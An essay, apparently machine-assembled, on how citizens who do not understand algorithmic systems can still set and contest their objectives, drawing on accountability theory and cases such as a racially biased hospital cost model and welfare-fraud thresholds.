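# Democratic Accountability for AI Objectives When Citizens Do Not Understand How the Systems Work

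## What it means to be accountable for a system's objective

Democratic accountability for AI objectives is the power of citizens, mostly through the people they elect, to decide what automated systems are for and to hold someone responsible when those systems go wrong. Governments use such systems to screen job applicants, estimate whether a defendant will offend again and select benefit claims for investigation. Companies use them to rank what people see online. Few citizens could explain in technical terms how these systems work, and most legislators probably could not do much better. Political theorists have argued since Plato over whether people without expert knowledge can govern, and automated systems raise a specific version of that question.

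A welfare agency may use software to flag possible fraud. A citizen can say that it should find people who claim money they have no right to and leave everybody else alone, even though she cannot say which records it compares, how it turns them into a score, or why it picked out her neighbour. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) points to error-prone systems of this kind in the US state of Kentucky and the Indian state of Telangana, which falsely flagged people for fraud. Kentucky withdrew its system, but social work there stayed automated and deskilled.

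An objective, here, is what the people behind a system want it to achieve. It includes the target (finding fraudulent claims), any constraints (perhaps a ban on using nationality as a clue) and the weights given to competing aims, such as how much a wrongful accusation counts relative to a missed fraud. Operational understanding is knowledge of how a system produces its outputs. The citizen in the example has almost none, but she may know a good deal about what the system does to people, especially if it once stopped her own payments by mistake.

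### Explaining, answering and facing consequences

People use "accountability" for nearly anything good that a government might do. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow definition that someone could check. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

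Scholars dispute whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, a minister's resignation, and a career destroyed by bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot enforce anything, but they can expose a failure to a parliament that can put pressure on the minister.

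The definition excludes several practices that are often called accountability. Publishing the full source code of the welfare agency's fraud model is transparency, which Bovens considers an important precondition for accountability. But if no particular body has the job of reading the code and demanding answers, the agency has not yet accounted to anyone. Inviting the public to comment on the plan before launch is participation, which lets people contribute views to a decision. Accountability in Bovens's sense looks backward, so it requires a later stage at which the agency must defend what it did.

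Setting an objective and contesting it are separate activities. When a legislature tells the agency to pursue fraud but never to suspend a payment before a caseworker has looked at the file, it exercises control beforehand. When claimants later force the agency to defend the thousand suspensions that happened anyway, they hold it to account. Each is weak without the other. Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous kind because courts judge conduct against detailed standards that already exist. A forum judging a fraud model likewise needs an earlier statement of what the model was supposed to do. Control also depends on accountability, because officials who expect hard questions tend to adjust their policies in advance, and an instruction that no one can enforce afterwards does not have this effect.

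Bovens wrote about European institutions, but his definition applies well enough to software. A program cannot feel an obligation or lose its job, so it can never be the actor. Some person or organisation must therefore fill that role for every system, and much of the difficulty is identifying who.

### The chain from voters to the system

Political accountability, as Bovens describes it, runs along a chain of delegation. Voters hand power to representatives, who in a parliamentary system hand most of it to ministers, who hand much of theirs to civil servants. Explanations travel the opposite way. The party that delegates a task is the principal and the party that carries it out is the agent (a formal theory covers what goes wrong between them when the agent knows more), and everyone in the middle of the chain is both. A system bought from a supplier makes the chain longer:

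voters → legislators → minister → agency → vendor → system

The added links are weaker than the old ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a 2025 paper on why people feel they lose control, notes that governments write the contracts and in principle decide who answers to whom, but that vendors, standardised tools and dependence on existing infrastructure reduce government control in practice. Once software has replaced an agency's own experts, taking the task back becomes expensive because the people who knew how to do it have left. Kentucky's experience fits this pattern.

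*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) uses a hiring example to show how answerability fails when officials do not understand the systems they use. A personnel officer uses software that rates applicants from their CVs. Her managers encourage her to use it for every post, give her little time to do otherwise and train her badly, so she doesn't know that it is unreliable for some of the jobs she fills. When a rejected candidate asks for reasons, she answers truthfully that the rating looked like the fairest method available. Her answer is worthless because she does not understand what she relied on, but blaming her would be unfair because her managers set the conditions. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a result that an outsider cannot tell whom to question.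 Loi and Spielkamp add that answerability exists in form only if the public may question the agency but has no right to an answer from the developer.

They do not blame this on the opacity of modern machine learning, because delegation fails in the same ways with quite simple software and with arrangements that involve no computers. That seems right, and it counts against the idea that citizens would regain control if engineers could make the models understandable. Even with a perfectly understandable model, the personnel officer would still have the same managers and the same afternoon to fill the post.

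The chain is different when a private company writes the objective. Loi and Spielkamp describe a woman who joins a social network because all her friends use it. Its designers built it to maximise the time she spends looking at the screen, although an afternoon out with those friends would do her more good. She uses the system but is in no sense its principal, and she cannot credibly threaten to leave while her friends are there. Voters delegated nothing to the company either, so the public has to act through legislation, regulators and courts. Bovens's definition allows for this because it does not require the forum to be the principal. A court, for example, can judge a defendant to whom it never assigned a task. Courts and regulators can therefore hold a developer to account for an objective that no citizen chose, but the company still chooses the objective unless a law says otherwise.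 Some AI developers publish behaviour documents, which state how their models should act, but publication alone gives readers no power over the contents.

### What people know, and what surveys measure

Researchers can test how much the people at the top of this chain know with survey questions that have right answers, or they can ask people to rate their own knowledge. Self-ratings reflect confidence as well as knowledge. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may sincerely report that she knows a lot about AI but not know that a scoring model handles her benefit claim.

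The philosophical argument relies mostly on surveys of general political knowledge. *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (Christiano, 2019) summarises about sixty years of these surveys in the United States, in which between 30% and 60% of people get basic questions wrong, and richer and better-educated respondents do better. The usual explanation is that ignorance of politics is rational, as the economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains very little from spending hours becoming well informed. If this explanation is sound, it should apply more strongly to machine learning, which takes longer to learn than basic political facts such as which party controls Congress. This is an extrapolation, though, since the surveys measure knowledge of politics, not AI. Legislators have more reason to study AI because their votes count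 for more, but they also vote on other subjects, such as hospitals and defence, and much of what they learn about a system may come from the company that sells it.

Christiano accepts the survey results but denies that they prove the sceptics' conclusion. He points out that people do just as badly on questions about what is in their food, how their machines work and what the tax code says, yet they can eat, drive and file their returns by relying on cues from others who know more. He adds that when excluded groups gained the vote, policy moved towards their interests, and he cites the economic historian Gavin Wright's argument that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 improved the economic fortunes of Black Southerners and many poor whites.

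The history is good evidence that ill-informed voters can still have effects, but it may be weaker evidence about automated systems. A family notices whether its children have a school, but a scoring model's mistakes fall on scattered individuals. Each may suppose that hers was the only one, and other people may see no sign of a problem. For accountability, it would be more useful to know whether people can say what a given system is for and how many wrongful accusations they would tolerate for each fraud it catches than whether they can pass a quiz on neural networks. Someone could fail the quiz and still have clear views on both.

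### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), Thomas Christiano looks for a role that would leave citizens "in the driver's seat" and still give them time for work and family. He proposes that citizens choose the aims of society and everyone else in the political division of labour faithfully pursues them. Citizens must make these aims definite enough to guide policy and decide the trade-offs when aims conflict. He gives this job to citizens rather than specialists because people disagree too deeply about values for any public standard to identify the moral experts.

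Under this theory, voters or their representatives would decide whether the welfare agency should pursue fraud and how much wrongful suspicion is too much, while engineers would choose the model. This division almost exactly matches the one between an objective and operational understanding, so it matters a good deal whether the theory works.

In the first version of Christiano's view, a society counted as democratic so long as its institutions pursued the citizens' aims, whether or not the citizens could tell. The philosopher Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that this was unattractive, and he now holds that citizens need reasonable confidence that their aims are being pursued and some means of responding when that confidence fails. He thinks they can have this confidence without becoming experts if parties and researchers compete and have reason to expose each other's bad work, so that "alarm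 bells go off" when the science behind a policy is seriously deficient. On this view, a citizen need not inspect the fraud model herself if someone capable of judging it would raise the alarm. Christiano concedes that people hear such alarms unequally. The affluent are better informed, partly because of the jobs they do, and politicians pay more attention to them. Welfare claimants are therefore among the people this mechanism is least likely to serve well.

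The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks the gap is much larger. *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who tells the captain where to sail. The owner can see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti, but voters often can't tell whether the government has done what they asked. Brennan imagines that they elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment then doubles. The party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in a terrible economy. To tell which, voters would need the social science that the scheme was meant to spare them. A fraud model raises the same problem. If it flags twice as many claims as last year, fraud may have risen or the model may have got worse. The objection is serious, but it applies less fully to automated systems than to national economies, because a person whom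 the agency wrongly accuses knows that the accusation is wrong.

A second objection is to the distinction between aims and means. Brennan argues that nobody can sensibly rank environmental protection against economic growth without some idea of how much of one must be given up for the other, which is a factual question. Herzog's *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* (2020) discusses a related objection from the political theorist Cristina Lafont, that the distinction suggests citizens only have to justify their basic aims to each other, when many important disputes are about the laws meant to achieve those aims. Many engineering choices also involve both aims and means. For example, some machine-learning methods for scheduling electric-car charging use the grid very efficiently but give drivers little say over when they charge, while others sacrifice some efficiency for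 flexible hours. Whoever chooses the method also decides how much drivers' convenience matters, perhaps without realizing it.

Herzog replies that some debates do fit Christiano's picture, and suggests climate engineering and the regulation of chemicals. Deference to experts in such fields isn't blind, because they know more. She worries about what citizens should do when two camps of experts disagree, or when corporations pay for a counter-opinion to create doubt. That worry seems the better one to pursue. A blurred line between aims and means is an inconvenience if someone can refer the value-laden engineering choices to those higher up for a decision, but it becomes a real loss of control when the only people able to spot those choices work for the vendor.

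### Should knowledge carry more weight?

The political scientist Robert Dahl questioned whether the people who know the facts should also decide the aims, as one might conclude when the two are so tangled. He called this idea guardianship and traced it to Plato and Confucius. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile in 1985, he tested it on nuclear strategy, the case most favourable to it, since few policies are as complex and none has larger consequences. Yet decisions about nuclear strategy depend on questions such as which targets are morally permissible and whether surrender could ever be better than continuing a war. Even judging a risk acceptable depends on how bad one thinks the outcomes are and how willing one is to gamble with them, as well as on the probabilities. Dahl saw no reason to think the few people who make nuclear policy have any special moral competence, and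 he suspected that their training might weaken their moral sense.

The argument applies to software with little change, since skill at training a classifier doesn't give anyone special insight into how much a false accusation should count. But it also raises a problem for Christiano, because Dahl stresses how closely moral and empirical questions are linked. If they are, citizens who don't know the facts are also poorly placed to set aims. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, sets out and disputes Dahl's further arguments that an elite that knew the moral truth might not act on it without popular control, and that only the people themselves can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko answers that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

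Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), he described a version in which everyone can still vote. Each person states their policy preferences, takes a short test of basic political knowledge and reports their demographic details. Statisticians then estimate what a population with the same make-up would want if it were better informed. In earlier work he argued that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote at all. David Estlund had objected that such proposals commit the "expert/boss fallacy", the step from "you know more" to "you may rule me". In a reply reported by Econlib (2011), Brennan grants that superior knowledge does not by itself entitle anyone to power, but argues that restricted voting would be less unjust than letting the incompetent decide for everybody else.

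Christiano objects that any test of competence will be subject to partisan dispute, so the people it marks down will have good reason to think that others give their interests less weight. *Finding the Epistocrats* argues that there is no way to identify politically competent people. Malcolm, in *Epistocracy and Public Interests*, defends universal suffrage on the ground that a government that anyone can help vote out has to take everyone's interests into account. The statistical version of the scheme is also itself a computed system with an objective, few voters could explain how it works, and somebody would have to choose the test questions.

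### Whether more participation is the answer

One can reject epistocracy and still doubt that the public should have more say over AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about the technology. He argues that AI as such does not create a demand for democratic legitimacy, that wider participation duplicates existing institutions, and that it uses resources in ways that cause further injustices. He adds that popular involvement has moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices its advocates care about. He would leave fine-grained choices, such as which data to train a model on, to developers, and keep democratic control for broader ones, such as standards of performance. He proposes instead to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

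How much of this holds depends on the system. The welfare agency's software is used by a state that coerces people, so the demand for legitimacy already applies, whatever one thinks about AI in general. The charging example also suggests that detailed choices are sometimes the political ones. Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes the opposite view from Himmelreich and distinguishes two levels of democratic control. "Weak" control covers only the state's own use of AI, which should be transparent, governed by valid law and supervised by an authority independent of the executive. "Strong" control extends to all AI and includes deciding whether a field such as child protection should use it at all. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that experts and interest groups now settle most such matters among themselves, but concedes to Himmelreich that democratic decisions require a lot of resources and that the public cannot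 guide every technical choice. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first sight but mistaken, while allowing that democratization may have real drawbacks. According to an essay in Publix, many people accept unilateral decisions by large technology companies because only the companies seem to have the know-how. The essay looks to journalists and activists to push for direct democratic control.

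These positions are more compatible than the titles suggest. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) observes that experts can decide some kinds of cases and the public others, or that the two can handle different steps of a single decision. For instance, the public might list the reasons that bear on a question, and experts might then either add reasons the public missed or remove those they reject. Experts have much more power in the second variant, because removing reasons gives them the final say over which ones count, whereas adding reasons leaves the public's in place.

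## How a public goal becomes a number, and what a non-expert can judge

How the public and experts can divide the work depends on which design choices involve value judgments, and more of them do than one might expect. Before an agency can use software to look for welfare fraud, someone has to decide what the search is for, choose a measurable proxy for fraud, select the past cases used to train the software, exclude information it may not use, set how suspicious a claim must look before it is flagged, and tell caseworkers what to do with a flag. These steps look technical or clerical, and politicians rarely take any of them.

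### From an aim to a score

A law can leave its purpose vague, but automating a decision requires a precise objective for the program to optimise. *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (Coyle and Weller, 2020) points out that having to make objectives explicit may expose policy trade-offs that had been obscure. Diane Coyle's Brookings essay, *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, gives two examples. A government making emergency loans during the pandemic could write the eligibility rules without deciding whether it mainly wanted to save jobs or get its money back. To automate the decision, it would have to pick one goal or give each a weight. Likewise, people who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can accept the same sentencing guidelines, as long as they don't have to agree on what the guidelines are for.

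Coyle isn't sure that such candour is good for politics, because compromises "work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". An explicit aim does give a forum a standard to apply, but an aim can be explicit in the code and still unknown to outsiders. For example, the British government did not say beforehand that its 2020 exam-grading algorithm aimed to prevent grade inflation.

Once the aim is set, designers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) gives the example of COMPAS, software that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Nobody observes every crime, so the designers of such tools use re-arrest instead. Research cited in the paper found that police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same behaviour. A model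 can therefore predict arrests well and still be wrong about who commits crimes. The welfare agency has a similar problem, because its records include only the frauds that past investigators proved, which depend on whom they chose to investigate.

Designers also decide whose behaviour counts as normal. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops from accepting food stamps after software found suspicious patterns in their card transactions. The shops served mostly Muslim East African customers. The software had flagged large purchases minutes apart and sums in whole dollars, which are unusual for groceries. A Seattle reporter, Florangela Davila, found ordinary explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three. Many families had no car, so they made fewer trips and bought more each time, sometimes a whole goat to freeze, and they ordered meat by the dollar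 rather than the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that whether to build one fraud model for everybody or separate models for different groups is a policy decision. Any customer of those shops could have explained the problem to the department without using statistics.

Some assumptions are harder for an outsider to spot. PredPol, a program that dozens of US police departments adopted without any public process, used mathematics from seismology. It assumed that a crime makes others more likely nearby, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks, and that this effect fades with time and distance. Crimes may or may not spread like that, and people report them much less evenly than instruments record earthquakes. A resident is unlikely to discover this assumption on her own, but she could question it once somebody told her about it.

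Constraints specify what a system may not do or use. Wisconsin used the COMPAS software in sentencing, and a defendant named Loomis challenged it, partly over its use of gender. The state replied that COMPAS compared each offender with a group of the same gender. The state's highest court heard the case but could not determine how the software took gender into account. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government's lawyer conceded that using gender might raise a serious constitutional question, but advised the court not to take the case because nobody knew how COMPAS used it. As far as Mulligan and Bamberger can tell, Wisconsin had left the treatment of gender to the vendor.

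The last step is how staff use the result. Some places require judges to justify on the record any decision that departs from a risk score. This takes time, and it exposes a judge to blame if someone she releases despite a high risk score commits a crime. She is still allowed to overrule the score, but she has good reasons not to. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues more generally that human reviewers often arrive after others have fixed the objectives and trade-offs, and can only check the outputs those choices have shaped. For example, a caseworker who reviews a flagged claim can see whether the claimant looks honest, but not whether the agency should have flagged so many claims.

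### What an agency buys

Vendors make most of these choices because governments buy more systems than they build. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes a US senator as saying in 2023 that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. It also reports that experts think the share is higher in state and local government.

Agencies typically buy software through the same procedures as other goods. Procurement law protects competition, price and fair bidding, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. A US agency must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons when it makes policy, but contracts are exempt. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, says its predictive models are "internal enforcement policy" and need no public feedback. Its own Taxpayer Advocate unsuccessfully proposed that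 policies inside its software go through the same review as written instructions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, local governments can also get AI without the usual call for bids, in which case even procurement officers may not examine it.

Mulligan and Bamberger describe how little agencies know about the systems they buy. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman used open-records laws to ask 42 agencies in 23 US states about six kinds of algorithmic program. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how its developers had built it. Most of the others had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how anyone would measure its success. This evidence is several years old, and some agencies have probably improved. But in many cases the public could not have learned the objective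 by asking the agency, because the agency had no record of it.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such design choices as policy and to deliberate about them in the open. Engineers make hundreds of decisions that affect nobody's rights, and holding a hearing on each would be slow and would exhaust the public before it reached one that mattered. The proposal therefore depends on somebody being able to tell which choices matter, but the best-documented wrong choice looked entirely sensible when the developers made it.

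### When spending stood in for sickness

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick out the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the software's inputs, outputs and objective, along with records of what later happened to the patients, a combination that outside researchers seldom get.

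The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software, which did not use race, gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer rule that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of patients selected automatically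 rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The reason was that the developers had used cost as a proxy for sickness. They trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the reasonable view that sick people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles: transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. The software predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so a manufacturer that checked its predictions against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

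The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the quantity to predict. They compared the riskiest 3% of patients under each:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

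Each of these is a defensible measure of who needs help, and choosing among them nearly doubles or halves one group's share. The choice depends more on what the programme is for than on technical skill. There is a case for predicting costs if the programme exists to save money, but it is a poor choice if the aim is to help the sickest people. Anyone who knows that some people get less care than they need can see why.

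Doctors could have corrected the scores but mostly didn't. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score. This supports Santoro's doubts about human review. Although the doctors knew their patients, they considered them one at a time and so could not see that the whole ranking was biased.

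When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Changing only the prediction target, to a mixture of health and cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers began working unpaid with the company on a better version.

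New York's financial and health regulators responded quickly, writing on 25 October 2019 to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the software (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). They told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). In a statement, UnitedHealth welcomed the finding that the model was "highly predictive of cost" (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). The finding was true, but predicting cost was the problem. An industry analyst made the better objection that the study covered only one medical centre and that good practice is to use several kinds of information. The manufacturer's own replication answers the point about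 the single centre.

Federal law has since both strengthened and weakened protection against discrimination. In 2024 the US health department prohibited discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions, and told health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify relevant uses. Providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology warned that reorganisation and new priorities had made the department's enforcement plans unclear. A court later struck down the parts of the rule on gender identity and left the rest in force (Federal Register, 2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that drops disparate impact, meaning unequal effects whatever the intention, as a ground for finding racial discrimination under Title VI, the civil-rights law for federally funded programmes. A complaint about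 the cost model would probably have needed that ground, because the model did not use race and there is no sign that anyone intended the result.

Members of the public could judge this choice of proxy as well as anyone, but they could not have discovered it. Finding the fault took researchers with unusual access to the data, and by then the software was already in national use.

### The price of one more fraud

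The choice of threshold is easier to put to the public, because people can compare the options by counting who is affected. Suppose the welfare agency has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are committing fraud. Its software scores every claim, and the agency must decide what score should trigger a flag. It is considering a strict threshold, which flags few people, and a loose one, which flags more.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Change |
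|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 400 | 1,000 | +600 |
| Frauds caught | 120 | 170 | +50 |
| Frauds missed | 80 | 30 | −50 |
| Honest people flagged | 280 | 830 | +550 |

Moving from strict to loose catches 50 more frauds and wrongly flags 550 more people, or 11 for each extra fraud. The move is worth making only if missing a fraud is more than 11 times as bad as flagging an honest person. The data don't show how much worse it is, but a citizen can have a good opinion about that without seeing the model.

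The loose threshold flags 830 honest people and catches 170 frauds, which is fewer than five honest people for each fraud. An official who quoted only that average would make the loose threshold look better than it is, because the extra frauds it catches come with many more wrongful flags per fraud than those the strict threshold already catches. If the agency refuses to choose a weight, a vendor might tell the software to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats a missed fraud and a wrongful flag as equally bad. By that measure, a program that never flagged anybody would score best, with 200 mistakes against 360 for the strict threshold and 860 for the loose one. The Bennett School (2020) notes that a model's objective function, the quantity its training tries to minimise or maximise, depends heavily on subjective policy decisions even when it looks like neutral arithmetic.

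Before answering, a citizen would also need to know what happens to the people who are flagged. A reasonable person might accept 11 flags that each lead to a letter asking for a payslip, but not even one that stops a family's income. She would also want to know who the 550 people are. If most of them speak the same minority language, there is a different problem that the ratio doesn't show.

She would also have to take some figures on trust. The agency cannot count all 200 frauds because it never investigates most claims. To estimate how many it misses, it would have to check a random sample of the people it didn't flag. She can choose between the options somebody else selects, but she can't tell whether a better model would catch 170 frauds while flagging only 400 people.

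In practice, the supplier's default may determine the threshold. Amazon sold its face-matching program, Rekognition, with the confidence threshold preset at 80%, although its manual recommended 99% for many police uses. When researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union used the default, the program wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to photographs of people who had been arrested. A disproportionate share of those members were Black or Latino. Mulligan and Bamberger note that the default had no particular relation to police work, yet it determined how many innocent people a police department would have to look at.

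Telling people about such choices afterwards may not be enough. *Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* argues that retrospective disclosure suits problem formulation, the stage at which designers choose a proxy, but not error trade-offs. In the hospital case, the manufacturer could replace its proxy once researchers had exposed it. Disclosing a threshold afterwards is less useful, at least when the harm is hard to reverse. Some of the people whom the agency wrongly cut off might lose their homes before learning that it had considered such errors acceptable. The paper describes specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose, as an even harder problem. Even disclosure in advance is very difficult in that case, presumably because designers can't disclose a choice they don't know they have made.

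### What officials should have to justify

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), argues that most proposals for explaining government algorithms explain the wrong thing. She lists five things that someone could be asked to justify:

1. why a particular person received a particular decision;
2. why the rule that produced it is a good one;
3. why the system optimises the measure it does;
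4. how, and how well, its designers trained it to do so;
5. what the system does across society to the relations between people and to the distribution of benefits and burdens.

Technical work on explanation focuses on individual decisions and the rules behind them. Pamuk thinks citizens need answers about the measure, the training and the social effects to hold a government to account.

Pamuk first criticizes the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for a person to get another result. For example, an immigration agency might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her if she had had more money in the bank. Defenders like these explanations because ordinary people can understand them and use them to change the outcome and plan their lives, and because the agency doesn't have to reveal its model. Pamuk accepts that they give people power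 to get what they want, but argues that they also give the state power over those people. The applicant can follow the advice or ignore it, but she can't examine it, and if the goal matters enough to her, she has no real choice but to follow it. Usually many different changes would have worked, and whoever designs the system decides which ones to mention.

Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, which might be to arrive on time for appointments, stop drinking, or move house. Frightened parents would probably obey, whether or not the advice made sense to them. Human officials also set conditions, but Pamuk replies that parents can argue with an official, that an official's conditions are more likely to make intuitive sense, and that people who comply with an algorithm make its predictions more accurate, which makes it harder to reform.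 This argument is more persuasive for child protection than for a benefit claimant who would be grateful to hear that their form lacks a payslip. In both cases, the explanation covers only facts about the individual, and even a thousand such explanations would not reveal that the agency was flagging 11 honest people for each extra fraud.

Pamuk also criticizes technical transparency, an approach she sees in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Developers disclose details of the model and use other software to show which inputs influenced a result. This software commonly builds a simpler model that imitates the original, and someone has to judge which parts it should imitate closely. The public then gets too much information, most of it unintelligible, and too little help interpreting it. Officials often don't understand it either, so they hire experts, frequently from the company that made the system.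 Pamuk thinks transparency gives these experts more power than it gives citizens, because they can choose what to explain and already have to make value judgements about what counts as bias. She doesn't oppose disclosure, but thinks other institutions are needed to check the experts.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some could see how the model worked, and others saw only its prediction. Seeing the workings of a simple model made people better at anticipating its predictions, but people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the detail overloaded them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made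 people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

These results are evidence against the idea that an on-screen explanation will make a claimant or caseworker a reliable check. They don't show that Pamuk's alternative works, because the participants judged individual outputs rather than a system's aims. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) claim in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that justifications meet people's needs for information and affect whether they accept or contest a decision, but theirs is a position paper, not an experiment.

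Pamuk instead proposes a system-level justification, a public defence of the whole system, including its data, its rule, the people who operate it and its results. The officials who buy and use the system must present this defence to the public, although they may ask the designers to defend particular choices. They must also connect the technical choices to values that people recognise.

She illustrates the difference with "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. It used AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and the press reported 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. A counterfactual explanation would show a student which phrases to delete, and would mostly teach other students to keep quiet. Technical transparency might produce a list of heavily weighted phrases, and experts would then argue about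 what they meant. A system-level justification would require officials to explain how they defined "pro-Hamas", what examples they used to train the software, whether they looked for supporters of every terrorist group or only some, and, as with the welfare agency's threshold, how many visas they were willing to revoke by mistake to avoid missing one sympathiser.

### Lawful, reasonable or politically acceptable

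Several other writers agree that algorithms need justification but would judge it by different standards. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr hold that administrative law does not require an intuitive link between a system's inputs and its decisions. Pamuk accepts that they are right about existing law but argues that citizens can reasonably ask for more than the law does. New rules create winners and losers, and governments normally defend them politically, as they do a budget.

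The philosopher Seth Lazar sets a more demanding procedural test. As Pamuk reads him, power exercised through AI is legitimate when it has proper authorisation, follows clear rules and does not discriminate. She replies that the British exam-grading algorithm met all three conditions and the public still found it unfair. She explains the disagreement with a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Forensic accountability means judging conduct against existing rules, while agent-centred accountability lets a principal judge an agent's work by standards the principal chooses. Pamuk thinks citizens should have the second kind because the government set the system up in their name. This gives up some of the clarity that Bovens valued in legal accountability. Officials who obeyed every rule might still be punished under a standard that nobody had mentioned when they bought the software,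 though elected politicians already face that risk.

Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation, and she requires the explanation to justify the decision too. In the example from Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms*, it isn't enough to tell Loomis that he scored as high-risk because of his criminal record. The explanation must also include the claim that a criminal record is a suitable guide to future offending. Pamuk instead asks for a justification of the system, but it would be a mistake to drop the justification of individual decisions. Defending the loose threshold well in public means accepting in advance that the agency will flag 830 honest people. Hearing that the threshold was democratically sound doesn't help a woman who is one of them. She needs to know what the agency holds against her so that she can show it is wrong.

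Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) also put justification ahead of transparency in *All you need is…. justification*, but they ask that the algorithm itself be able to help people understand why its decision is correct. This could help the woman if it worked, though it would not give the public an official to question about the number of flags.

Binns (2017) argues in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that the principles used to justify a decision should meet the democratic ideal of public reason. As Pamuk reads him, this means decision-makers must rely on values that nobody could reasonably reject. She objects that citizens would then passively receive good reasons without helping to decide what counts as a good reason. She would let officials offer partisan and controversial reasons and let the public argue over them.

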